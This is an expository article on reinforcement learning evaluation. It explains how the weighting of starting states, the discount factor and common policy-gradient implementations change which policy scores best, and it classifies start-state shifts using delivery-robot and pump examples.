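# When Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Scored on Starting States They Will Not Meet in Use

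## States, values and the weighted performance score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually score a trained agent by running it many times and averaging the total reward it collects on each run. That average depends on where the runs start. A delivery robot tested only from its depot can score well and still do badly when it starts in a side street. To work out when this matters, and by how much, we first need to define the average exactly.

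### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action; one step later it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, specify an MDP by its states, actions, transition function, reward function, discount factor and initial state distribution. The initial state distribution matters most for the question of starting states.

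Take a small robot that has to bring one parcel to one customer.

- The **state** is the robot's location.
- The **action** is the direction in which it drives for the next minute.
- The **transition function** gives the probability of each next location, for every location and action. A crossing that traffic blocks one time in ten would leave the robot where it was with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that every move succeeds.
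- The **reward** is −1 for each minute on the road, plus 12 on handing over the parcel, which ends the run.

The process is "Markov" because the next location and reward depend only on the present location and action, not on how the robot got there. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a low battery slowed the robot down, the state would have to include charge as well as location. A starting state therefore doesn't have to be a place. In the textbook's example of a robot that collects empty soda cans, the only state variable is whether the battery charge is high or low, so a distribution over starting states is given by the probability that the robot begins with a high charge.

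A **policy**, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks actions: for each state it gives the probability of each action. The **return** of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards scaled down:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The **discount factor** γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, of its full value. γ can equal 1 when every run ends, as it does for both of the delivery policies below. Discounting can also replace the one-point penalty per minute. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues give a navigation example in which the only reward is 1 at the goal. A state from which the policy needs d steps has value γ^d, so shorter routes have higher values.

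The **value** v_π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π from then on. For example, the robot could follow either of two policies, with γ = 1. Under policy P, it takes the main road and reaches the customer from the depot in 2 minutes, so the depot's value is 12 − 2 = 10. From one side street, it drives 8 minutes back to the depot before taking the main road, so the trip takes 10 minutes and the value is 2. Under policy Q, the robot stays on the back roads and reaches the customer in 4 minutes from the depot and 5 from the side street, so the values are 8 and 7.

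P's value in the street equals its value at the depot minus the 8 points it loses on the way back: 10 − 8 = 2. This is a case of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of any state under a policy to the values of the states that follow it.

### From many values to one score

A policy has a value for each state, and these values can differ widely. Sutton and Barto give the example of a 25-cell grid in which an agent moves at random, gets 10 points in one special cell and 5 in another, and loses a point when it bumps into the edge. With γ = 0.9, the policy's value ranges from 8.8 in the best cell to −2.0 in a corner. The average over all 25 cells, weighted equally, is about 0.9, but few cells have a value close to that.

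This makes it awkward to rank policies. Sutton and Barto call one policy better than or equal to another if its value is at least as high in *every* state. Neither P nor Q meets this standard against the other, because P has the lower value in the street and Q has the lower value at the depot. Naik, Shariff and colleagues point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that the test gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of policies incomparable. An explicit objective gives each policy a single number, so every pair can be compared, but getting that number requires deciding how many points in the street are worth a point at the depot.

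That exchange rate is the **state weighting** d, a set of non-negative weights, one per state, that add up to 1. The **performance measure** is the weighted average

J_d(π) = Σ_s d(s) v_π(s).

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021) write the objective in this general form, for any d. They treat the usual score for tasks that come in separate runs as the case where d is the distribution of start states. Naik and colleagues explain that the weights determine which states take priority when the agent cannot act optimally in all of them at once.

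The **training start distribution**, μ, is the distribution of an agent's starting states in training or testing. The **deployment start distribution**, ρ, is the distribution of its starting states in use. An ordinary test estimates J_μ(π), but the people who rely on the agent get the performance measured by J_ρ(π).

Evaluators usually get μ from the test set-up rather than choosing it to reflect what they care about. In Sutton and Barto's account, the environment resets after each run to either one fixed state or a state drawn from a fixed distribution. Whoever programs that reset also sets the weights. If 90 of 100 test runs begin at the depot, the average return gives the depot a weight of 0.9. Naik and colleagues observe that changing the start distribution amounts to scoring the policy on a different MDP with the same transitions.

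The symbols μ and ρ follow *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which measures a policy's performance under ρ while the learning algorithm starts from μ. Other papers use the letters differently. In Graves and colleagues, μ is the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data, and in Naik and colleagues it is the state weighting in general.

Work on today's AI agents makes the same distinction, with tasks in place of states. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines one expected reward under the deployment task distribution and another under the distribution that the evaluation represents. It defines the evaluation's discrepancy as the largest absolute difference between the two over a class of agents.

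### The delivery robot, scored twice

Suppose the engineers start the robot at the depot in 90 per cent of their tests and in the side street in the other 10 per cent. In use, customers often switch it on wherever the last job ended, and only 40 per cent of runs start at the depot. Then μ has weights 0.9 and 0.1, ρ has weights 0.4 and 0.6, and the scores are

J_μ(P) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2  
J_μ(Q) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9  
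J_ρ(P) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2  
J_ρ(Q) = 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4

P scores 1.3 points higher than Q in the test, and Q scores 2.2 points higher than P in deployment. The robot, the roads and the rewards are the same in both pairs of lines. Put in minutes, P averages 2.8 per delivery in the tests and Q averages 4.1, while in use P averages 6.8 and Q averages 4.6.

The drop in score from test to deployment is also much larger for P (4.0 points) than for Q (0.5). An engineer who expected the change of starting states to lower every policy's score by about the same amount would still pick P, and would get 2.2 points less per delivery, on average, than with Q.

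The ranking flips at a weight that one can compute. Let w be the weight on the depot and 1 − w the weight on the street. Then

J(P) = 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w  
J(Q) = 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w

The two scores are equal when 7w = 5, or w = 5/7 (about 0.714), where both policies score about 7.71. P scores higher above that weight and Q scores higher below it. P is 2 points better at the depot and Q is 5 points better in the street, so the depot needs 2.5 times the street's weight for P to match Q. If P were worse still in the street, the crossover would move closer to 1, and even a test with very few street starts could rank the policies in the same order as deployment.

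The crossover also depends on the discount factor, because the values do. At γ = 0.9, with the same routes and rewards, P has a value of about 8.90 at the depot and −1.86 in the street, while Q has values of about 5.31 and 3.78. The crossover falls to a depot weight of about 0.61. At a depot weight of 0.65, Q scores higher without discounting but P scores higher at γ = 0.9, so two teams that agree on how to weight the starting states can still disagree about which policy is better because they discount differently.

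### Where an agent begins and where it goes

The weights in J_μ and J_ρ belong to the states in which runs *begin*. How often a policy passes through each state while it runs is a separate matter, the **visitation distribution**. Sutton and Barto, in a later chapter of the same textbook, connect the two for tasks that come in separate runs. Let h(s) be the probability that a run begins in state s, and η(s) the average number of time steps that the agent spends there per run. Then

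η(s) = h(s) + Σ_s′ η(s′) Σ_a π(a|s′) p(s|s′, a),

where p(s|s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. In words, an agent spends time in a state either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere else. For a discounted problem, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues define the corresponding distribution by giving a visit at time t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t, so that early visits count for more.

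With the deployment weights of 0.4 and 0.6, policy P spends an average of one time step per run at the depot. Runs that start there contribute 0.4, and street runs, which all go back through it, contribute 0.6. Policy Q never returns to the depot, so its average is 0.4. The start distribution is the same for both policies, but the visitation distributions differ because the policies do. Someone reading a log of where P has been would see the depot in every run and could easily conclude that the robot usually starts there.

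Confusing the two distributions also makes the score wrong. A value already includes everything that happens after the start. If an analyst weighted P's values by its visits to the two places, 1 and 0.6 per run, the result would be (1 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / 1.6 = 7.0, although the average delivery earns only 5.2. This calculation counts each pass through the depot as a new, easy job. Some objectives deliberately weight values by visits, but they don't measure how well the robot does per delivery.

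The distinction is sharpest when nobody resets the agent. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that learns to close a door. In ordinary training, a person or a mechanism reopens the door after each attempt, and standard benchmarks reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. In their setting, the environment draws a starting state only once, at the beginning of training, and the robot must then open the door itself to practice again. Most of the states it visits during training therefore result from its own actions, but the policy is still judged by its expected return over many starting states drawn from ρ.

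In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish the initial-state distribution from the visitation distribution for a related reason. They list the initial-state distribution as one of five components that generate an agent's experience. They class a change in the visitation distribution as an effect, because new road conditions or a new policy could produce it just as well as new starting points.

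### When one policy dominates another

The choice between P and Q depends entirely on the weights. Another policy, R, takes the main road from the depot, as P does, and the back roads from the street, as Q does. Its values are 10 from the depot and 7 from the street.

| Policy | Value at depot | Value in street | Score under μ (0.9, 0.1) | Score under ρ (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
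| Q | 8 | 7 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| R | 10 | 7 | 9.7 | 8.2 |

R **dominates** P and Q: in every state its value is at least as high as theirs, and in some state it is higher. This is the comparison that Sutton and Barto use, and it holds whatever the weights, because

J_d(R) − J_d(P) = Σ_s d(s) [v_R(s) − v_P(s)]

is a sum in which no term is negative. For the robot the difference is 5 points times the weight on the street, so R and P tie only if every run starts at the depot. R's lead over Q is 2 points times the weight on the depot, which vanishes only if every run starts in the street.

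The converse also holds. If one policy scores at least as high as another under *every* weighting, it does so under the weightings that put everything on a single state, where the score is the policy's value in that state. Being at least as good in every state is therefore equivalent to being at least as good under every weighting. So when neither of two policies meets this condition against the other, as with P and Q, some weighting favours the first and another favours the second.

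Whether a policy like R is available depends on which policies the agent can carry out. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the agent can carry out any policy, there is always one that is best from every starting state. An engineer who has R can choose among the three policies without knowing ρ, but still needs ρ to predict how well the robot will do, because R scores 9.7 in the tests and 8.2 in use.

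## Common choices of state weighting and the use each assumes

Unless one policy dominates all the others, as R does for the delivery robot, someone has to choose the weights in J_d. Each of the five common choices suits a particular way of using the agent and can favour the wrong policy when the actual use is different.

### The start-state objective

The **start-state objective** weights each state by the probability that a run begins there:

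J_d₀(π) = Σ_s d₀(s) v_π(s).

Here d₀ is the start distribution the evaluator uses, μ in a test or ρ in deployment. The objective suits an agent like the delivery robot, which someone places in a state, leaves to finish a job, and then places somewhere else.

Weighting by the start-state distribution fits badly when the agent starts once and then runs indefinitely. Naik and colleagues give as examples routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre. Such an agent may never return to its start states, or even come near them. A cooling controller might start with every machine at room temperature and never see that state again. With discounting, a test that always begins there mostly measures how the agent performs soon after starting.

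### The excursions objective

Often the data come from a different policy than the one under study. A company may have years of logs from an old controller and want to learn a new one from them. Researchers call this **off-policy** learning, and the old controller is the behaviour policy, b. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, scored the new policy by

J_exc(π) = Σ_s d_b(s) v_π(s),

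where d_b(s) is the long-run share of time steps that b spends in state s. (If the work comes in separate runs, one can join them end to end to define this share.) Their reason was practical: the data arrive in those proportions. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) presents the off-policy objective in the same form.

Graves and colleagues call this the **excursions objective** and say its use is justified when the agent normally follows b and π takes over at some moment from wherever b has brought it. For example, a household robot might tidy rooms all day and have a separate policy for driving to its charger. The battery can run low anywhere, so the charging policy's performance in each place should count in proportion to the time the robot spends there while tidying. d_b is then a good estimate of the charging policy's deployment start distribution.

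The objective is misleading when the new policy will *replace* b. Suppose a company's delivery robots all follow policy P, which always uses the main road, and begin 65 per cent of their runs at the depot and 35 per cent in the side street. The engineers are deciding whether to switch to Q, which stays on the back roads. From those starts P scores 7.20 and Q scores 7.65, so they should switch.

But P's street runs all pass back through the depot, so its log holds one depot visit per run and only 0.35 street visits. If the engineers weight the two places by those visits, leaving out the roads in between, the depot gets 1/1.35 of the weight, or about 74 per cent. With these weights, P scores 7.93 and Q scores 7.74. The extra weight on the depot comes from P's detour, which a robot following Q would never make.

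The weights can also change during training. Many learning programs use experience replay, which reuses data generated by earlier versions of the agent's policy. d_b changes as the stored data change, so two excursion scores from different points in training weight the values differently.

### Interest functions

One can keep the old data and still choose the weights. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, let the user assign each state a degree of **interest**, i(s) ≥ 0, that expresses how much an accurate value there matters. Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, put the same function into the score for choosing a policy. Graves and colleagues call the result the **weighted-excursions objective**:

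J_i(π) = Σ_s d_b(s) i(s) v_π(s).

With i(s) = 1 everywhere, this is the excursions objective. With i(s) = d₀(s)/d_b(s), the behaviour policy's weights cancel and the start-state objective returns:

Σ_s d_b(s) · [d₀(s)/d_b(s)] · v_π(s) = Σ_s d₀(s) v_π(s).

For the robots that follow P, the depot's interest is 0.65/0.741, or about 0.88, and the street's is 0.35/0.259, or about 1.35. These factors undo the effect of the detour, and Q again scores higher.

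Imani and colleagues describe a simpler setting for the start-state case, in which interest is zero outside the start states. This is enough when there is one start state, but with several the interest must also vary among them. An interest of 1 at both the depot and the street would bring back the 74 per cent weight on the depot, because the log mixes visits that begin a run with visits that pass through. Counting only the visits that begin a run solves this. They make up 65 per cent of visits at the depot and all visits in the street, and 0.65 to 1 is the same proportion as 0.88 to 1.35.

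Interest suits cases in which the user knows where the policy will take over. For the charging policy, the user could set interest to 1 in states where the battery is low and to 0 elsewhere. To target deployment, the user can replace d₀ with ρ, provided that b visits every state in which deployment can begin. If no robot ever entered an alley, d_b is zero there and no choice of interest can give the alley any weight. Rare states cause a milder form of the same problem. A state that makes up 0.1 per cent of the log and 10 per cent of deployment starts needs an interest of 100, so a few records can determine the score.

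Interest determines only how much each state counts in the score. The "emphatic weightings" in these papers' titles concern how strongly a learning algorithm should then adjust the policy in each state.

### A uniform or fixed reference distribution

An evaluator who does not know where the agent will start may weight all states equally. With N states, each state has weight d(s) = 1/N, and the score is the plain average of the state values. More generally, an evaluator can fix any reference distribution in advance, such as equal weights on 200 recorded traffic situations. The same weights then apply to every policy, whichever policy collected the data, so scores from different teams or years remain comparable.

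A weakness of uniform weighting is its dependence on how somebody divided the world into states. If the robot's map has one state for the depot and one for the street, each gets half the weight, and Q outscores P by 7.5 to 6.0. If a new map divides the depot into four loading bays, with the same travel times from each, the depot holds four of the five states. P then outscores Q by 8.4 to 7.8, although the driving is the same. For continuous quantities, the choice of variable has a similar effect, since a distribution that is uniform over a vehicle's speed is not uniform over its kinetic energy. A uniform weighting can also give weight to states that never occur, such as a parked robot with its motor at full power.

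Naik and colleagues raise another objection for tasks that never end. If the weights are arbitrary and the discount factor stays below 1, the agent has to maximise its near-term reward in a set of states that somebody must specify, because it cannot learn from its own experience which states they are. They accept that this could be useful in some applications. It is a reasonable requirement for an emergency controller, for example, which has to work when started from any fault on a known list.

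### What discounting does to a long deployment

Discounting brings in a second weighting. The start-state objective adds up expected rewards over time,

J_d₀(π) = E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …,

so everything after step n carries a share γⁿ of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the first 69 steps carry half of it, and everything after step 500 carries 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If a robot makes one decision a minute, 500 steps take 8 hours and 20 minutes. In a deployment of 30 days, the remaining 29-and-a-half days or so share that 0.7 per cent. At γ = 0.999 the share after step 500 rises to about 61 per cent, although almost nothing is left after the first week.

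The same sum can run over states instead of time:

J_d₀(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π^γ(s) r_π(s), where d_π^γ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(S_t = s).

Here r_π(s) is the expected one-step reward from state s, and d_π^γ is the discounted visitation distribution. A discounted score is therefore a weighted average of one-step rewards, with more weight on states near the start.

A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) has a problem with two states and two actions that one can think of as a pump. Running the pump for a minute costs 0.75 if it was off and earns 0.25 if it was already on. Leaving it off earns nothing. From a cold start, the policy "always run" has the value

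−0.75 + 0.25γ/(1 − γ),

while "never run" has the value 0. At γ = 0.5, always running is worth −0.5, so never running wins. The two are equal at γ = 0.75, and at γ = 0.9 always running is worth 1.5. Yet anyone who leaves the pump on for more than four minutes makes a profit.

At γ = 0.5, the better policy also depends on whether the pump is on or off when tests begin. If it is already on, always running is worth 0.5 and beats never running. Yet after the first minute, "always run" earns the same in both cases. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) objects to discounting in never-ending tasks partly because it makes what the agent learns depend on the initial state distribution, even though the start should not matter in the long run.

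### The average-reward objective

The **average-reward objective** removes this dependence by scoring a policy on its reward per step over an unlimited run:

r̄(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) r_π(s).

The weights d_π are the policy's **stationary distribution**, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state under that policy. If the agent's state has this distribution at one step, it has the same distribution at the next. "Always run" earns 0.25 per minute in the long run and "never run" earns 0, whether the pump starts warm or cold.

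At first sight this is a different kind of score from J_d, because it averages rewards instead of values. But averaging *values* with the stationary weights gives the same ranking. Write p_π(s′|s) for the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ under π. The Bellman equation splits each value into the next reward and the discounted value of the next state, so

J_d_π(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) r_π(s) + γ Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_s′ p_π(s′|s) v_π(s′)  
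= r̄(π) + γ Σ_s′ d_π(s′) v_π(s′)  
= r̄(π) + γ J_d_π(π), so J_d_π(π) = r̄(π)/(1 − γ).

The second line holds because one step leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. For the pump that always runs, the formula gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 at γ = 0.5, which is the value of the "on" state. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same factor for every policy, the discount factor does not affect which policy ranks first.

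A discounted algorithm can fail to maximise average reward when its γ is low. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can choose between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. Common algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in the present state, so at a low γ they take the smaller reward. They don't account for how the choice changes how often the agent will be in each state.

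In the pump example with γ = 0.5, the policy "run only if already on" has a value of 0 from a cold start and 0.5 from a warm one, compared with −0.5 and 0.5 for "always run". It therefore dominates "always run" and scores at least as high under every *fixed* weighting. But from a cold start it never earns anything, while "always run" goes on to earn 0.25 a minute. Dominance in discounted values doesn't settle the average-reward ranking, because average reward weights states by how often each policy visits them in the long run.

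Raising γ towards 1 closes the gap in principle, because above some critical discount factor the policy with the best discounted values also has the best average reward. For the pump, the critical value is 0.75. Naik and colleagues explain that the value generally depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance, and that most algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1. They recommend maximising the average reward directly.

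That advice suits a server that runs for years but not a short deployment, because the long-run average ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. If people switch the pump on from cold for two minutes at a time, each use loses 0.5 points. If an early mistake can trap the agent permanently, the long-run average depends on the agent's starting state, and a single stationary distribution no longer describes the policy.

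Average reward per step can also mislead when work comes in separate runs. If each run starts as soon as the last one ends, this average equals the mean return per run divided by the mean run length. A robot that earns 6 points in one minute then ranks above one that earns 10 points in two minutes. That ranking is right if parcels are always waiting, but wrong if the robot makes only one delivery each morning.

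### How common training code changes the weighting

A team can choose an objective carefully and then train on different weights without noticing. This happens in **policy gradient** methods, which describe a policy by adjustable numbers θ, often the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly shift them in the direction that raises the score fastest. For the discounted start-state objective, that direction is

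∇J_d₀ = E[ Σ_t γᵗ q_π(S_t, A_t) ∇log π(A_t|S_t) ].

Here q_π(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s, and the last factor is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. The discounting inside q_π reduces rewards that come long after the action, and the outer factor γᵗ reduces the effect of actions that come long after the start. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) write the same gradient with the discounted visitation distribution as its state weighting, and note that many methods used in practice have the wrong weighting.

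Implementations usually depart from the discounted weighting by dropping the outer γᵗ while keeping the discounting inside q_π. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 should have a weight of about 0.007 in the update, but these implementations give it a weight of 1. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight left out the outer factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed this out.

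Nota and Thomas also worked out the weights that result. Without γᵗ, the update equals Σ_s w(s) ∇v_π(s), where

w(s) = d₀(s) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} Pr(S_t = s).

The correct update would weight states by d₀ alone. Dropping the factor adds a weight of 1 − γ for every later visit. In a run of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the later visits add 9.99 to the starting state's weight of 1, so the starting state has about 9 per cent of the total. The code therefore trains the agent mostly on states it reaches later, even if the team meant to optimise performance from the starting state.

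Nota (2022) shows in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* that summing the *discounted* values with these weights, without rescaling, gives exactly the *undiscounted* return from the start. The usual code would therefore follow the gradient of the undiscounted return, except that it treats the weights as fixed when they change with the policy.

Because of that omission, the update may not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with a game of at most two moves. In the first state, the agent continues with probability x or ends the game. In the second, it wins 1 point with probability y. Separate parameters θ₁ and θ₂ control x and y, whose slopes are x′ and y′. The discounted score is γxy, so the correct update is (γx′y, γxy′). Without the outer factor, it becomes (γx′y, xy′).

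If these two numbers were the partial derivatives of some score, the derivative of the first with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁, because the order of differentiation would not matter. These derivatives are γx′y′ and x′y′, which differ whenever γ is below 1. The update is therefore not gradient ascent on any score, discounted or not.

The flaw does no harm in this game, because both versions raise x and y. More generally, when every state has its own parameters, dropping γᵗ multiplies each state's part of the update by a positive number, so a small enough step still won't lower the discounted score. When states share parameters, even a small step can lower that score.

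In a second example from Nota and Thomas, a single parameter sets the probability of action A in every state, and γ = 0. Always choosing A brings rewards of +1, −2 and +100, and always choosing B brings −1, +2 and −100. The correct update uses only the first reward, which favours A. Without the outer factor, the second decision also gets full weight, and its reward favours B twice as strongly. With γ = 0, the update leaves out the last reward, even though that reward follows from the second decision. Training therefore ends at B, the worst policy for both the discounted return (−1) and the undiscounted return (−99). Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that longer problems produce the same failure with γ at 0.99 or higher.

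A continuing task can have the same kind of mismatch. Suppose the pump runs with the same probability p whether it was on or off, and γ = 0.5. An update that weights states by the stationary distribution is zero at p = 0.5, so training can stop there. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* calculates that the gradient of the discounted score at this point (scaled by 1 − γ) is −1/16, which means that the pump should run less. The gradient of the average reward there is +1/16, which means that it should run more. The update is halfway between these two gradients, and p = 0.5 optimises neither objective.

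It is unclear how much this matters for working systems. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas limit the theorem to the plain update on data from the current policy, summed over each run. The theorem does not cover algorithms that replay old data, algorithms that add a bonus for randomness, or the fixed-batch objective of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. They also acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice and that nobody has fully explained why.

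Nota partly explains this by proving that the update differs from the gradient of the undiscounted return by at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 quickly enough as the training step size shrinks, the undiscounted gradient goes to zero, as in ordinary gradient ascent. But the constant in his proof grows with the number of states and the length of the runs, so the bound is weak for a large problem at a fixed γ.

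*Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) describes a version of PPO that restores γᵗ, and a method that instead learns a correction for each state. The learned correction makes the updates less noisy but requires training an additional model. A third approach avoids the discounted visitation distribution by estimating how each action value changes with the policy's parameters and averaging the result over the starting states.

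## What counts as a shift in starting states

Policy P earns the delivery robot 9.2 points per run in the tests and 5.2 in use, and only the starting places differ. In a real deployment, a robot may do worse than expected because it starts in new places, meets roadworks or runs on a cheaper processor, and these changes can happen together. A **start-state shift** is a difference between μ and ρ while the dynamics, rewards and observations stay the same.

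### Five components that can change

Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′).

Here o is what the agent observes in state s. On the first step of a run, p(s) is the start distribution. On later steps the state comes from the previous transition, so the start distribution enters once per run and the other four factors enter at every step. For the robot, a change in each would look like this:

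- **Start distribution:** customers switch the robot on in the side street more often.
- **Observations:** its location sensor is off by one block.
- **Policy implementation:** a cheaper chip rounds the policy's numbers, which changes some of the robot's turns.
- **Dynamics:** roadworks slow down the main road.
- **Rewards:** customers deduct money for late parcels.

Only the change in the start distribution leaves every value v_π(s) as it was. The effect on the score is then

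J_ρ(π) − J_μ(π) = Σ_s [ρ(s) − μ(s)] v_π(s),

which for P is −0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = −4. If roadworks also add three minutes to every trip on the main road, P's values fall from 10 and 2 to 7 and −1, and its score in use falls to 2.2. Putting the new weights on the old values would predict the first 4 points of the drop but not the other 3.

It can be hard to tell a new state from a new observation. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) describe a household robot that has only seen ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. They count this as a change in the starting states, because the room contains a different object and the camera works as before. They treat a change in what the owner wants, such as any fruit instead of apples, as a separate reward shift. Wibowo and colleagues likewise count a new background colour as a change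 in the starting state and a new camera angle as a change in the observations.

### Logs that miss the states a policy visits

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, and researchers often use "distributional shift" for the gap between the states in the data and those the learned policy visits. Suppose engineers train policy Q on logs from robots that followed policy P. Robots following Q take back roads that the logs barely cover, but they start in the same places and the roads are the same. Wibowo and colleagues treat this gap, like other changes in visitation, as an effect rather than a shift in any of the five components.

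The probability of a whole run shows the difference. Dividing its probability in use by its probability in the data gives

[ρ(s₀)/μ(s₀)] × Π_t [π(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t)] × Π_t [p_use(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)/p_data(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)].

In a start-state shift with a fixed policy, only the first factor differs from 1. In the offline gap, only the policy factors do.

Small differences between policies can add up to a large difference in the states they visit. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), on cars that share control with a human driver, uses a bound on how far two drivers' visitation distributions can differ, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all states. The bound is γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference in their action probabilities, measured the same way. If the drivers choose differently 1 per cent of the time, that average difference is 0.02. The bound is then 0.18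 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99, which is close to 2, the most that any two distributions can differ. If the drivers act identically, the bound is zero. This is correct only if they start from the same distribution, because identical drivers who start in different places will generally visit different states.

### Reweighted states and new ones

The delivery robot's shift from weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 is a **reweighting**, because every deployment start also occurs in the tests. The largest ratio ρ(s)/μ(s) is 6. If customers also switch the robot on in an alley that the tests never used, ρ has **new support**, meaning that it gives weight to a state where μ is zero. No reweighting of the test results can make up for the missing state, and bounds on the possible loss that depend on the ratio become infinite.

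A state that is never used as a start in training may still be familiar, because the agent can pass through it during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start has a non-zero probability of leading to it. An agent can't leave the set of reachable states by acting, so a policy that is optimal in all of them is also optimal from any new start among them. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a policy, because the agent mostly practises the routes its current policy tends to take.

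One experiment used a small grid of four connected rooms, with 40 training starts and 40 new ones. One test set changed only the agent's position and direction, so the agent could reach every new start by moving from a training start. Another also changed the doorways to a layout absent from training, which no sequence of moves could produce. Agents that explored for longer did about as well in training as the others, but better on both test sets. The optimality argument covers only the reachable starts, so any success in the new layouts depended on the neural network generalising.

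New starting states also differ in how unfamiliar they are. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes new combinations of familiar features from values outside the training range. For a robot trained only from starts at the depot with a low battery and in the street with a full one, starting in the street with a low battery would be a new combination. Starting with a battery lower than any in training would be outside the range.

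### A new maze layout

Whether a new maze is a new starting state depends on what the state includes. Kirk and colleagues include both the maze layout and the agent's position. The start distribution is then p(layout) × p(position | layout), and the layout stays fixed until the run ends. An unseen maze is a starting state that had zero probability in training. The transition function hasn't changed, because it already specifies which moves the walls block in every layout.

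Starting states can shift even when designers draw the training and test mazes from the same distribution, as in *Explore-Go* (2024), where tasks differ only in their starting state. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard test trains an agent on 200 levels and scores it on the full distribution. If the training distribution μ is the one from which the designers drew the 200 levels, there is no shift. If μ covers only those 200 levels, almost all of the test distribution ρ falls on states to which μ gives zero probability. Kirk and colleagues use the second definition, which describes the agent's experience.

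Other researchers classify the same changes differently. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats the level as a separate variable that can affect the transitions, observations, rewards and start distribution. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists six sources of shift, not including the start distribution, and calls a moved goal a "semantic shift".

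The state can also include too much. If it includes friction, a slippery floor becomes a new starting state too. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) notes more generally that any change over time can be treated as a change in an unobserved part of the state. We can therefore say whether a change is a shift in starting states only after fixing the state description. Wibowo and colleagues put mazes and static scenery in the starting state, and friction and mass in the dynamics. This convention is useful because an agent can often see the walls before it moves but may not notice low friction until it slides.

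The resulting category is broad. Seven of the 11 studies they classify involve a change in the start distribution, and all seven alter the scene or the task, for example by moving hazards or targets, rather than moving only the agent. They count both mild weather changes and new road layouts as changes in the start distribution. In driving results they took from the benchmark RL-ViGen, an image-based method called SVEA scored about 8 per cent above its training level in mildly changed weather and about 96 per cent below it on new road layouts. New levels can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

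### Taking over midway

When a person hands control to a driving policy partway through a trip, the starting-state distribution ρ is the distribution of states at handover, as it was for the household robot's charging policy. If the policy was trained on drives that start from a parked car but takes over at motorway speed, its starting states have shifted, even if every trip still begins in a car park.

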